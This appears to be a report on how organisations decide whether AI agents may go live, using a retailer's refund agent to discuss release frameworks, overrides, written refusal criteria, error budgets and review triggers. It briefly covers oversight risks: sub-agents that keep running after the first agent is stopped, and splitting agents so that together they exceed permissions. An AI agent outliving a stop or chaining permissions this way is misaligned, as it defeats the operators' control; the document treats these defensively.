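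### Release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI laboratories write their own rules about who can stop a release. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025, and Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table compares OpenAI's revised framework with the policy Anthropic followed during 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses and advises | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI staff | Staff who report on the model's capabilities and safeguards |
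| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
| Who oversees the decision | The board, which can reverse it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which learn of a decision to proceed before the company acts on it |

At both companies, the staff who examine a model can flag a problem, but the power to block belongs to the chief executive or people close to the chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release until the company deals with a safety concern, but this helps only if the committee hears about the concern in time.

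Anthropic gave the deployment decision to two people, one of them the responsible scaling officer, who could presumably block a release by disagreeing. Jared Kaplan, who took that role in 2024, was also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. He had all the standing that bank regulators want in someone who challenges a decision, but much less independence than they want. An outside reviewer would have been independent enough but would have had too little standing.

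Both frameworks are about severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. A laboratory could release an agent with a key that grants more access than it needs, and the decision might never reach the people listed in the table unless the key posed a risk of that severity.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and removed its pledge to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. It also thought some of the strongest safeguards were very hard for a single company to achieve.

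Anthropic's argument is plausible if its competitors are less careful and a pause would not persuade them to slow down. But a company is most tempted to cut its safety work when competitors are close behind, which is when a promise to pause would matter most. OpenAI's framework also accounts for competition. It lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

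Ordinary organisations can't use this argument. If the retailer delays its refund agent until Monday, a competitor's refund agent doesn't become more dangerous. The retailer may lose some sales, but it can include those in the cost of the delay.

### Overrides

Kovrr accepts that a business should be able to launch over an objection if someone accountable signs the decision. It opposes overrides that leave no record, because the organisation then lacks both the control and any evidence that it chose to proceed without it. Committees can advise, but Kovrr wants one named person to sign each approval, since nobody feels responsible for a decision that belongs to a team.

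A record is of little use if nobody who might question the decision sees it, as with Mulloy's waivers. OMB requires agencies to report waivers outside the agency, which is stricter than Kovrr's proposal on this point. The retailer could similarly send every override to the chief executive within a day, with the reviewer's original wording attached so that nobody can soften it.

The retailer should also count how often senior managers override a refusal. If they override nine out of ten, the approver can in practice only flag problems, even if every record is complete. But a company that never overrides a refusal isn't necessarily well run, because its approver may be refusing only agents that no senior manager wants.

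An approver's authority also depends on who can override it. If the refund agent's sponsor, who already wanted to launch on Friday, can overrule the approver, the approver has no more power than a reviewer. At a minimum, the person who decides on an override should not have promised anyone the Friday launch.

### A signature does not remove the risk

An override usually produces a signed risk acceptance. Blakley warns companies never to count this as fixing the problem, because signing records the decision without removing the business exposure.

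Suppose the retailer launches ten agents in a year, each with a key that adds a 3% yearly chance of a serious loss. A senior manager signs a risk acceptance for every key, and the security department marks all ten problems as closed. If the risks are independent, the retailer still has a 26% chance of at least one serious loss within a year, though its records show no open problems. Keeping accepted risks on a separate list would let the board see how many there are.

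Blakley's preferred measure could hide the same thing. He describes a company that tracks the percentage of important projects delivered within agreed limits, with their material risks "addressed or explicitly accepted" by the business owner. A company that fixed every risk and one that accepted every risk could both score 100%. He does propose a separate rule against scoring an acceptance as a fix, and he suggests rescoring projects that cause security or operational costs after launch. Without those additions, a manager under pressure could raise the score by accepting more risks.

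Accepting a risk can still be the right decision. Blakley used to work for a company that processed $50 billion in online payments a year, and he says a payment platform doesn't shut down every time security staff find an urgent vulnerability. The company often chose to delay a repair after weighing the danger of an attack against the cost of interrupting payments, and it could isolate the affected system in the meantime to reduce the danger. The retailer could likewise launch on Friday with the broad key but cap the total value of refunds per day until the engineer replaces the key.

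A risk acceptance should also have an end date, as a federal authorisation can. If a manager accepts the risk of the administrator key only until the following Friday, the engineer has a week to replace it. Without an end date, the key will probably become permanent, because its permissions are harder to narrow once the agent is working.

### Should the business owner decide?

Kovrr says security staff should assess an agent, but the business owner responsible for the process the agent works in should decide whether it goes live. It calls a security department's refusal of a business project "a fight security loses on a long enough timeline". It expects owners to decide more carefully because they have something at stake, and owners can't later dismiss the decision as a technical matter.

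Others would not let the owner decide, because owners are rewarded for launching. The refund agent's product owner might listen to the reviewer, consider the key in good faith and still choose to launch on Friday. The bank regulators' concern about misaligned incentives supports having an independent approver, and so do Liang's experiments, in which newcomers were much more willing to drop a failing product. But the regulators also hold that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on how a bank organises its departments.

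Kovrr's prediction that security will lose, even if accurate, could be a reason either to take the decision away from security staff or to give them enough authority to win. Thiokol's reversal the night before Challenger's launch suggests that formal authority alone may not be enough.

The argument for giving the business owner authority to block a deployment is much stronger if the owner suffers the consequences. In Blakley's account, several people share those consequences. The owner who authorised the agent is accountable to the board, but the technology budget, an incident reserve or insurance may pay for the cleanup, and IT, security and legal staff do the repair work. An owner in this position risks some embarrassment from an incident but may lose a bonus for missing the launch date.

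The earlier refund agent example can show how much this matters. In that example, waiting costs $100,000 and lowers the yearly chance of a serious loss by three percentage points. The business owner in the table bears the same shares of the delay and the loss as the manager did. The independent approver's shares are also invented, on the assumption that an approver is blamed for a tenth of a loss but is hardly affected by a delay.

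| Who decides | Share of the delay's cost | Share of the loss | Waits if the possible loss is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears everything | 100% | 100% | $3.3 million |
| Business owner | 100% | 10% | $33 million |
| Independent approver | 1% | 10% | $330,000 |

The owner launches too early when the possible loss is between $3.3 million and $33 million. The approver waits unnecessarily when it is between $330,000 and $3.3 million. The owner's worst mistake costs the company about $900,000 on average, because launching avoids a $100,000 delay but carries an expected loss of $1 million. The approver's worst mistake costs about $90,000.

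An independent approver makes sense for agents that could do enormous damage, but not for every agent. A company may have hundreds of minor agents and only a few dangerous ones, and many small delays can do more harm than one large mistake. The owners of minor agents could reasonably decide for themselves whether to deploy them.

The person who would be blamed for a security incident should have some power over the launch, even if someone else makes the final decision. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine cites a survey by the software company Splunk in which 78% of chief information security officers were concerned about personal liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports experts' view that security chiefs need authority to match their accountability. A security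 chief who can only flag problems has good reason to flag everything, because a long list of warnings is the only protection available, and this makes a serious warning easy to miss.

The *Infosecurity Magazine* article recommends writing down, before the next deployment, who may approve an agent and how much autonomy they may give it. It would also require legal or compliance staff to sign off on any agent that handles financial transactions, customer commitments or regulated data, which would include the refund agent. The article presents such records mainly as evidence that a company took reasonable care, which may help a security chief in court without making the agent any safer. It also cites a law firm's analysis that since January 2026, defendants in California can't escape liability merely by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Courts there may therefore ask who approved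 the agent.

The retailer could combine the two approaches by having the product owner normally decide but letting the approver block any agent that meets a written refusal criterion. Only an executive accountable for both the cost of the delay and the full possible loss could override that refusal. This may be the chief executive, who could be hard to reach at short notice, so the retailer should agree before the review starts that the agent stays off until the chief executive answers.

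## What written grounds for refusal contain

If the retailer lets its approver block any agent that meets a written refusal criterion, someone has to write the criteria before anyone submits an agent. The approver then has to explain each refusal to colleagues who wanted the launch. The criteria and the explanations both need careful wording, because a sponsor who can dispute what a rule means will probably do so the day before a launch.

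### Naming what is missing

Kovrr argues that most refusals fail because reviewers express them as discomfort. If the retailer's reviewer tells the sponsor that the refund agent seems risky, the sponsor can answer that it seems fine. But if the reviewer reports that nobody has tested how to stop the agent, the sponsor has to show that somebody has or ask for a test.

Kovrr says a refusal should name the missing evidence and what would change the answer. The reviewer commits to approving the agent once the evidence arrives, which makes it hard for colleagues to call the refusal obstruction. The refusal also gives them a task they can finish, unlike making a reviewer feel comfortable. Kovrr is a vendor, and it gives no cases or figures to support this argument.

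A reviewer can also obstruct a launch by asking for facts one at a time. If the reviewer asks for a list on Monday, a test on Tuesday and a signature on Wednesday, three days are lost even though the reviewer named a fact and a remedy each time. The first refusal should therefore include everything that is missing, and the reviewer should add to it only if new evidence reveals a new problem.

Promising approval can also be risky, because a reviewer who promises it in return for a list of the agent's permissions may find the list alarming. It is safer to promise approval on the condition that a test shows the agent can't use certain functions.

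### Five facts to ask for before a launch

Kovrr proposes five facts an approver should require. Each is available before the agent runs on live systems, and people who aren't machine learning engineers can check them.

Written grounds for refusal first define the agent's scope by listing all the systems, data and interfaces it can reach. They then identify, for each tool, which of the agent's actions people can undo. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

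The third fact is whose identity the agent uses. If it works through an employee's account, the log will record its actions as that employee's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a related problem with shared accounts, where investigators can identify the agent at fault but not the person accountable for it.

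The fourth is a tested way to stop this particular agent, with a measurement of how long stopping it takes. Reid and colleagues point out that some agents start other agents, which may keep running after someone stops the first one, so the test has to include them. The fifth is a named owner and a condition for retiring the agent.

Suppose the retailer has the following information about its refund agent on Thursday morning.

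| Fact | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | The engineer has listed all twelve functions |
| Reversibility | Staff can correct an address, but can't recover deleted order records or most refunds sent to a stranger |
| Identity | The agent has its own account |
| Tested stop | Nobody has tried to stop it |
| Owner and end date | The product owner, until 31 January |

Of the five facts, only the tested stop is missing, and the engineer could supply it in an hour. If the retailer required nothing else, the agent could go live on Friday with its administrator key. The five facts show that people know what the agent can do, but not that it should be able to do it. Kovrr separately recommends limiting an agent to the functions that someone has assessed, but the retailer also needs a criterion that requires the approver to refuse if nobody has limited the agent this way.

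### Google's error budgets

The closest working precedent for a refusal criterion is Google's error budget, an agreed limit on a service's failures. When a service exceeds its limit, Google halts new releases of it. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, the company judges developers largely on how fast they deliver, and site reliability engineers, who keep services running, on how reliable those services are. Each group therefore has a reason to resist the other, and an informal compromise may only reflect which engineers negotiate better.

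Product managers set an objective, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. The error budget is the remaining 0.1%. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team halts all changes and releases, except for security fixes and the most urgent repairs, until the service meets its objective again. A monitoring system counts the failures, so neither side has to trust the other's figures.

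Thurgood writes that the policy gives a team permission to concentrate on reliability and is not a punishment. If people disagree about the calculation or what to do, the chief technology officer decides. According to Google's *Implementing SLOs*, the product manager, the developers and the reliability engineers should all approve the policy beforehand. They should also record who wrote and approved it, when they will review it, and how they will settle disputes.

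Google claims that the error budget "removes the politics" from negotiations about risk. It also reports that developers begin to police themselves, because using up the budget would delay their own launch. Google is describing its own method, and it doesn't compare teams that use error budgets with teams that don't. It concedes that the method depends on reliability engineers having the authority to stop launches.

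Other companies were slow to adopt the idea. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) reports a survey, now six years old, in which only 46% of respondents' companies set service level objectives, so at most that share could have had error budgets based on them.

The retailer can't use an error budget to decide on Friday's go-live, because its agent hasn't run on live systems yet and has no failures there to count. An error budget, like DORA's failure rates, would also leave out excessive permissions that nobody has misused yet.

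An error budget could be more useful for deciding when a working agent should lose permissions. Suppose the refund agent issues 2,000 refunds in four weeks and the retailer requires 99.5% of them to be correct. The budget is 10 wrong refunds. After the 11th, the agent goes back to drafting refunds for staff to issue. Nobody has to propose restricting a successful agent, because everyone accepted the condition before it had succeeded. If the switch is automatic, nobody can excuse a small overrun either.

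Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep building features during a release freeze, the unreleased changes pile up and almost inevitably cause a series of broken releases afterwards. A refused agent could have the same problem if its team adds functions while it waits, because the reviewer would then receive a larger agent than the one they refused.

Early warnings can make a halt less surprising. In a policy that Google Cloud describes, reliability engineers first receive an automatic alert, then ask developers for help. They block releases only when a service has used up its 30-day budget and nobody has found the cause. The retailer's reviewer could likewise have warned the engineer about the administrator key as soon as the prototype worked.

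### The ProofAgent Index

An approver may have test results, compliance documents and several other kinds of evidence to consider together. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, combines them in the ProofAgent Index. It uses four scores from 0 to 100:

- evaluation (E), for how the agent behaved in tests,
- context (Q), for the quality of its instructions, tool descriptions and safeguards,
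- compliance (C), for evidence that it follows the relevant laws and policies,
- governance (G), for the organisation's ability to approve, monitor and control it.

The index is a weighted geometric mean of these scores. With equal weights, this is the fourth root of their product:

raw score = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4).

If the refund agent scores 95 for evaluation, 90 for context, 85 for compliance and 50 for governance, its raw score is the geometric mean, (95 × 90 × 85 × 50)^(1/4), or about 77.6. The ordinary average would be 80. The geometric mean is lower because it gives weak scores more influence. If an agent needs 70 to pass and the other scores stay the same, it could pass with a governance score as low as 10 under the ordinary average, but would need about 33 under the geometric mean.

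A governance score of 33 is still very poor, so Bousetouane adds hard blocks. These are conditions such as a prohibited use, a critical safety failure or missing compliance evidence that the law or a policy requires. If one applies, the final score can't exceed a cap set slightly below the threshold for review:

final score = min(raw score, review threshold − margin).

With an invented threshold of 70 and a margin of 1, the cap is 69. (Bousetouane's experiments use a threshold of 65 and the same margin.) If the retailer makes unnecessary administrator access a hard block, the refund agent's score falls from 77.6 to 69 and the agent doesn't pass. An agent also can't pass if evidence for any of the four scores is missing.

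Bousetouane's software shows the score before and after the cap, so a team can see progress on a blocked agent. If the retailer raises the governance score from 50 to 80, the raw score rises to 87.3, but the final score stays at 69 until the engineer removes the administrator access.

The capped score could mislead a sponsor, who may see 69 against a required 70 and consider the agent practically ready. Liang's students reacted this way when a product narrowly missed its minimum. The approver should therefore cite the hard block as the reason for refusal and leave out the score.

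Bousetouane works for the companies that develop the index, and declares this in the paper. He tested it on twelve configurations, which combined three AI models, two industries, and either a weak or a strong set of instructions and controls. He scored each configuration on 25 test exchanges and then used 10 different ones as an exam, which eight configurations failed. In 31 of the 32 pairs of a failing and a passing configuration, the failing one had the lower score, and the remaining pair was a tie.

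This is a good result, but the sample is small and the same software produced both the scores and the exams. Bousetouane credits the cap with making the predictions slightly more accurate, but his results table shows that the cap didn't change any of the twelve scores. All six blocked configurations were already below the threshold.

One of the failures supports using separate criteria instead of an average. A healthcare agent with a weak model scored 52 for behaviour but over 90 on everything else, which gave it 80 overall, and it then failed the exam. A rule refusing any agent with a behaviour score below 60 would have stopped it.

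The experiment doesn't test whether a score makes refusals easier to accept, because nobody in it had to refuse a colleague's launch. Kovrr would expect people to argue about the scores, since it thinks approvers should rely on facts rather than assessments of quality. An AI model assigns some of the scores in Bousetouane's system, so a sponsor could reasonably ask why it gave the agent a 50.

### How to word a refusal criterion

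AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* warns that checkpoints without stated criteria lead to inconsistent decisions. But written criteria can still be vague, or so narrow that a team can easily get around them.

| First attempt | Likely problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| No agent may have an administrator key | The engineer gives the agent two smaller keys that open the same functions | Refuse any agent that can use a function missing from its approved list, whether directly or through another agent |
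| Agents must have adequate human oversight | People disagree about what is adequate | Refuse any agent that can issue a refund above $50 without an employee's approval |
| There must be a way to stop the agent | The engineer describes a method that nobody has tried | Refuse any agent that nobody has stopped in a timed test |
| Every agent must have an owner | The team enters the name of a department | Refuse any agent unless a named employee has accepted responsibility for it until a stated date |

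The better versions describe something a reviewer can observe. They could still be bad rules, for example if $50 is so low that staff spend their days approving harmless refunds.

The rule about functions also depends on who writes the approved list, because a team could put all twelve functions on it. Rozen (2026), in *The CISO’s AI Agent Production Approval Checklist*, suggests comparing the permissions a team requests with the ones the agent uses during a trial. In his example, an agent requests access to 47 interfaces and uses three. The approver can cut the other 44, demand a written reason for each, or accept them on the record and set a date to review them. Rozen runs a company that sells software for such comparisons, but the method doesn't require his product. The team should have the chance to justify permissions that the agent rarely needs.

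### A refusal for the refund agent

On Thursday morning, the approver could send the product owner and the sponsor a refusal with two items.

| | Unnecessary functions | Untested stop |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Refuse any agent that can use a function missing from its approved list | Refuse any agent that nobody has stopped in a timed test |
| Evidence missing | A test in which the agent tries the nine functions it doesn't need and all nine attempts fail | The time between someone cutting off the agent's access and its last action |
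| Remedy | Make a key that opens only the three approved functions, then repeat the tests | Cut off the agent's access during a test and time the result |
| Person responsible | The engineer | The engineer |
| Time needed | Three working days, until Monday evening | One hour |

The approver should add that the agent may go live as soon as both tests pass. The sponsor can check every statement in the refusal, which contains no opinion about the engineer's competence or the agent's usefulness.

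A clear refusal can remove the suspicion that the approver is being difficult, but the sponsor still misses the Friday deadline and may be as angry as before. Missing Saturday's sale still costs $100,000, so the sponsor will want to know whether part of the agent can launch on time.

### A conditional approval for Friday

Conditional approval lets an agent go live with a smaller scope or extra checks, with stated terms for widening the scope later. Kovrr thinks this is usually the best decision because the business gets something useful while the reviewer accepts only a limited risk.

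The refund agent needs only three functions, but a key that opens only those three won't be ready until Monday. Suppose the engineer can spend Thursday building a relay, a small program between the agent and the order system. The relay holds an administrator key, passes on requests for the three approved functions, and rejects everything else. The agent never has the key. The approver could then allow the launch on these conditions:

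- The agent may look up an order, check whether the goods have come back, and issue a refund. By noon on Friday, the reviewer confirms that the relay rejects the other nine functions.
- The engineer cancels the agent's old key and completes the timed stop test before the launch.
- Refunds go only to the original card and can't exceed the price of the order. Staff approve any refund above $50 and help customers whose cards have expired.
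- The relay issues no more than $5,000 in refunds a day.
- The relay's key expires at midnight on Monday. The engineer replaces it before then with one that opens only the three functions.

With a daily limit of $5,000, the agent could issue at most $20,000 in refunds over the four days from Friday to Monday. Even if every refund were wrong, the retailer would lose much less than the $100,000 it would lose by missing the Friday deadline. The limit doesn't prevent the agent from showing one customer another customer's order, so the reviewer has to test for this separately.

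The expiry date keeps the administrator key from becoming permanent, just as an end date does for a risk acceptance. It also makes the sponsor want the new key as much as the reviewer does, because refunds will stop if the administrator key expires before the new one is in place.

A relay may contain mistakes, especially if an engineer wrote it in a day, and an attacker who broke into it would gain the administrator key. If building and testing the relay would take three days, the retailer could instead launch on Friday with an agent that only looks up orders and drafts refunds.

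### When an approved agent needs a new review

An approval covers an agent only as it was when reviewed. The national cyber security agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only at the first deployment, and other agents gradually come to rely on it. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments.

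Kovrr advises reviewing an agent again when it gains a tool, a data source or a new use, because nobody will remember the details ninety days after a launch. Rozen adds changes to the AI model or the agent's standing instructions, and any move to a more autonomous type of agent.

AWS would review some of these changes more lightly. Automated checks are enough for minor changes to the wording of instructions, while a colleague should also review a new tool. A new model, a new category of tools, greater autonomy or a change to the agent's safeguards needs approval from both a technical lead and the business owner. Repeating much of the review after every edit would give engineers a reason not to report small edits, so AWS's approach seems more practical. But a small edit can have a large effect if, for example, it deletes the sentence that tells the agent to refuse a second refund for the same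 order.

For the refund agent, the approval could require a new review before anyone

- gives the agent another function or data source,
- raises the $50 limit or the $5,000 limit,
- replaces the AI model,
- lets another agent give it instructions,
- uses it for anything except refunds.

The second item would apply if a manager raised the $50 limit to $500. Kovrr's three triggers would not, because the agent gains no new tool, data source or use.

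Triggers work only if someone notices the change. Rozen recommends software that compares the agent's behaviour with what the reviewer approved, since engineers will sometimes forget to report a change. The retailer should also keep a fixed review date, because the danger can grow even if the agent doesn't change. For example, criminals might discover that the agent refunds anything under $50 without asking a person.

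### Criteria that people evade or relax

Teams can evade a written rule by renaming their work. Google's *Introduction* describes operations teams that add a check to their launch reviews for every problem that has caused an outage. Developers respond with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "cherrypicks", two names for smaller changes. They also split up products so that fewer features need a review.

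A team could split an agent in the same way. One agent looks up orders and issues refunds, a second changes the receiving account, and each has a short list of permissions. If the first can send requests to the second, together they can send money to anyone. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for an agent that misuses its permissions on another's behalf. Reid and colleagues consider AI agents especially prone to this, because their models tend to trust the instructions they receive. The retailer's criterion therefore counts functions that an agent can use through another agent.

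The list of criteria should also stay short. If the retailer adds a criterion after every incident, a team will eventually have to meet fifty before launching anything, and will have more reason to avoid the review by calling its agent a script.

People can also relax the criteria themselves. Google acknowledges that a team struggling to launch features may choose a less demanding objective, which gives it a larger error budget. This can be sensible, because a service may be more reliable than its users need. But Google also advises teams to return to the policy's approval stage if a service has used up its budget and not everyone agrees to enforce the consequences, which reopens the rule when somebody has a strong reason to weaken it.

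The retailer could let people change a criterion at any time but apply the change only to agents that teams submit afterwards. The refund agent's sponsor could then argue on Thursday that the rule about functions is too strict, and might be right, but the rule would still apply on Friday. If the launch can't wait, a senior person can order an override under their own name.

### Dangers that need judgement

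Some dangers don't fit a written criterion. Rozen concedes that one item on his own checklist, whether the company can accept the worst thing the agent could do, is mainly a judgement. He still asks the engineer and the security team to sign a description of that worst case, naming the data that could leak and the systems that could be damaged. An approver can check that the description exists and is specific, but can't check whether the company should accept the risk.

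An approver with no written criterion to cite can still explain a refusal in terms others can examine. For the refund agent, the approver could give the earlier estimate that launching with the administrator key adds a 3% yearly chance of a $5 million loss. If the sponsor thinks the chance is 1%, they still have to negotiate, but they can discuss why their estimates differ instead of arguing over a feeling.

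The retailer could require the approver to block any agent that meets a written criterion for refusal. If the approver objects on judgement alone, the launch would pause until an accountable executive decides, within a day. This would let the approver raise a danger that nobody anticipated, without giving them an unlimited power to refuse. It would also make clear that an agent isn't guaranteed approval just because it meets none of the criteria for refusal.

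### Agents whose work nobody can list in advance

Reid and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that conventional risk assessment requires an organisation to describe each new activity fully before authorising it, which nobody can do for a general-purpose agent. The same agent may write a program in the morning and plan a conference in the afternoon, so an assessor who insists on a complete list of activities will never approve it.

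A refusal criterion about permissions remains usable for such an agent, because an organisation can list what the agent can reach without being able to list what it will do. But the list may not be very informative if one of the agent's tools is very general. A coding agent that can run any command on a computer has only one item on its list, which covers everything the computer's user can do. In that case, the reviewer should list the files, accounts and networks the agent can reach from that computer.

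Reid and colleagues discuss two alternatives to listing every activity. One is for people to approve the agent's plans, if someone has time to read them. The other is to gather evidence about the agent over time, which resembles the probation that AWS recommends and has the same limits.

The problem may be less common for customer-facing agents. Reid and colleagues found in discussions with companies that these agents mostly had narrow tasks and strict limits, while flexible agents mostly helped employees with work that people or software could check. But the researchers spoke to only a selection of companies, and the market is changing quickly. For now, the retailer can list what its refund agent does, so the objection applies more to its programmers' coding assistants.

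### A fast path for low-risk agents

If every agent needed the full review, teams with harmless agents would have the strongest reason to run them as shadow agents. Kovrr would sort agents with two questions:

- Can the agent do anything that people can't undo?
- Does it reach data or decisions that affect people outside the organisation?

If both answers are no, the agent gets a simple check and a decision within a day. An agent that suggests times for staff meetings from a shared calendar would qualify. The refund agent doesn't qualify, because both answers are yes.

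Kovrr expects the large majority of agents to qualify, but this depends on how strictly the approver reads the first question. On a strict reading, any agent that emails a colleague would need the full review, because nobody can unsend an email. The retailer could treat internal messages as reversible, since a colleague can send a correction, and keep the full review for agents that write to customers.

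The answers should depend on what the agent can reach. Rozen warns that engineers tend to describe an agent by its intended use, so an agent they call read-only may have credentials that let it change data. He advises choosing the higher level of risk when in doubt, because an unnecessary review does less harm than an incident. But if approvers have doubts about most agents, few will qualify for the fast path, and teams will start avoiding the review again.

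For the simple check, the retailer could ask for the list of permissions, the owner's name and an end date. A program could compare the list with the agent's actual credentials and reject any mismatch. AWS suggests that when an approver doesn't respond in time, a low-risk change to an agent can go ahead automatically, while a riskier one should go to a backup approver. The retailer could apply the same rule to new agents once the program has confirmed their permissions.

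Some teams will still describe a dangerous agent as harmless. The reviewer could fully examine one in ten fast-path agents after they launch. If teams misdescribed five agents in a year, the reviewer would have a 41% chance of examining at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). Examining one in four would raise this to 76%, but would take two and a half times as long.
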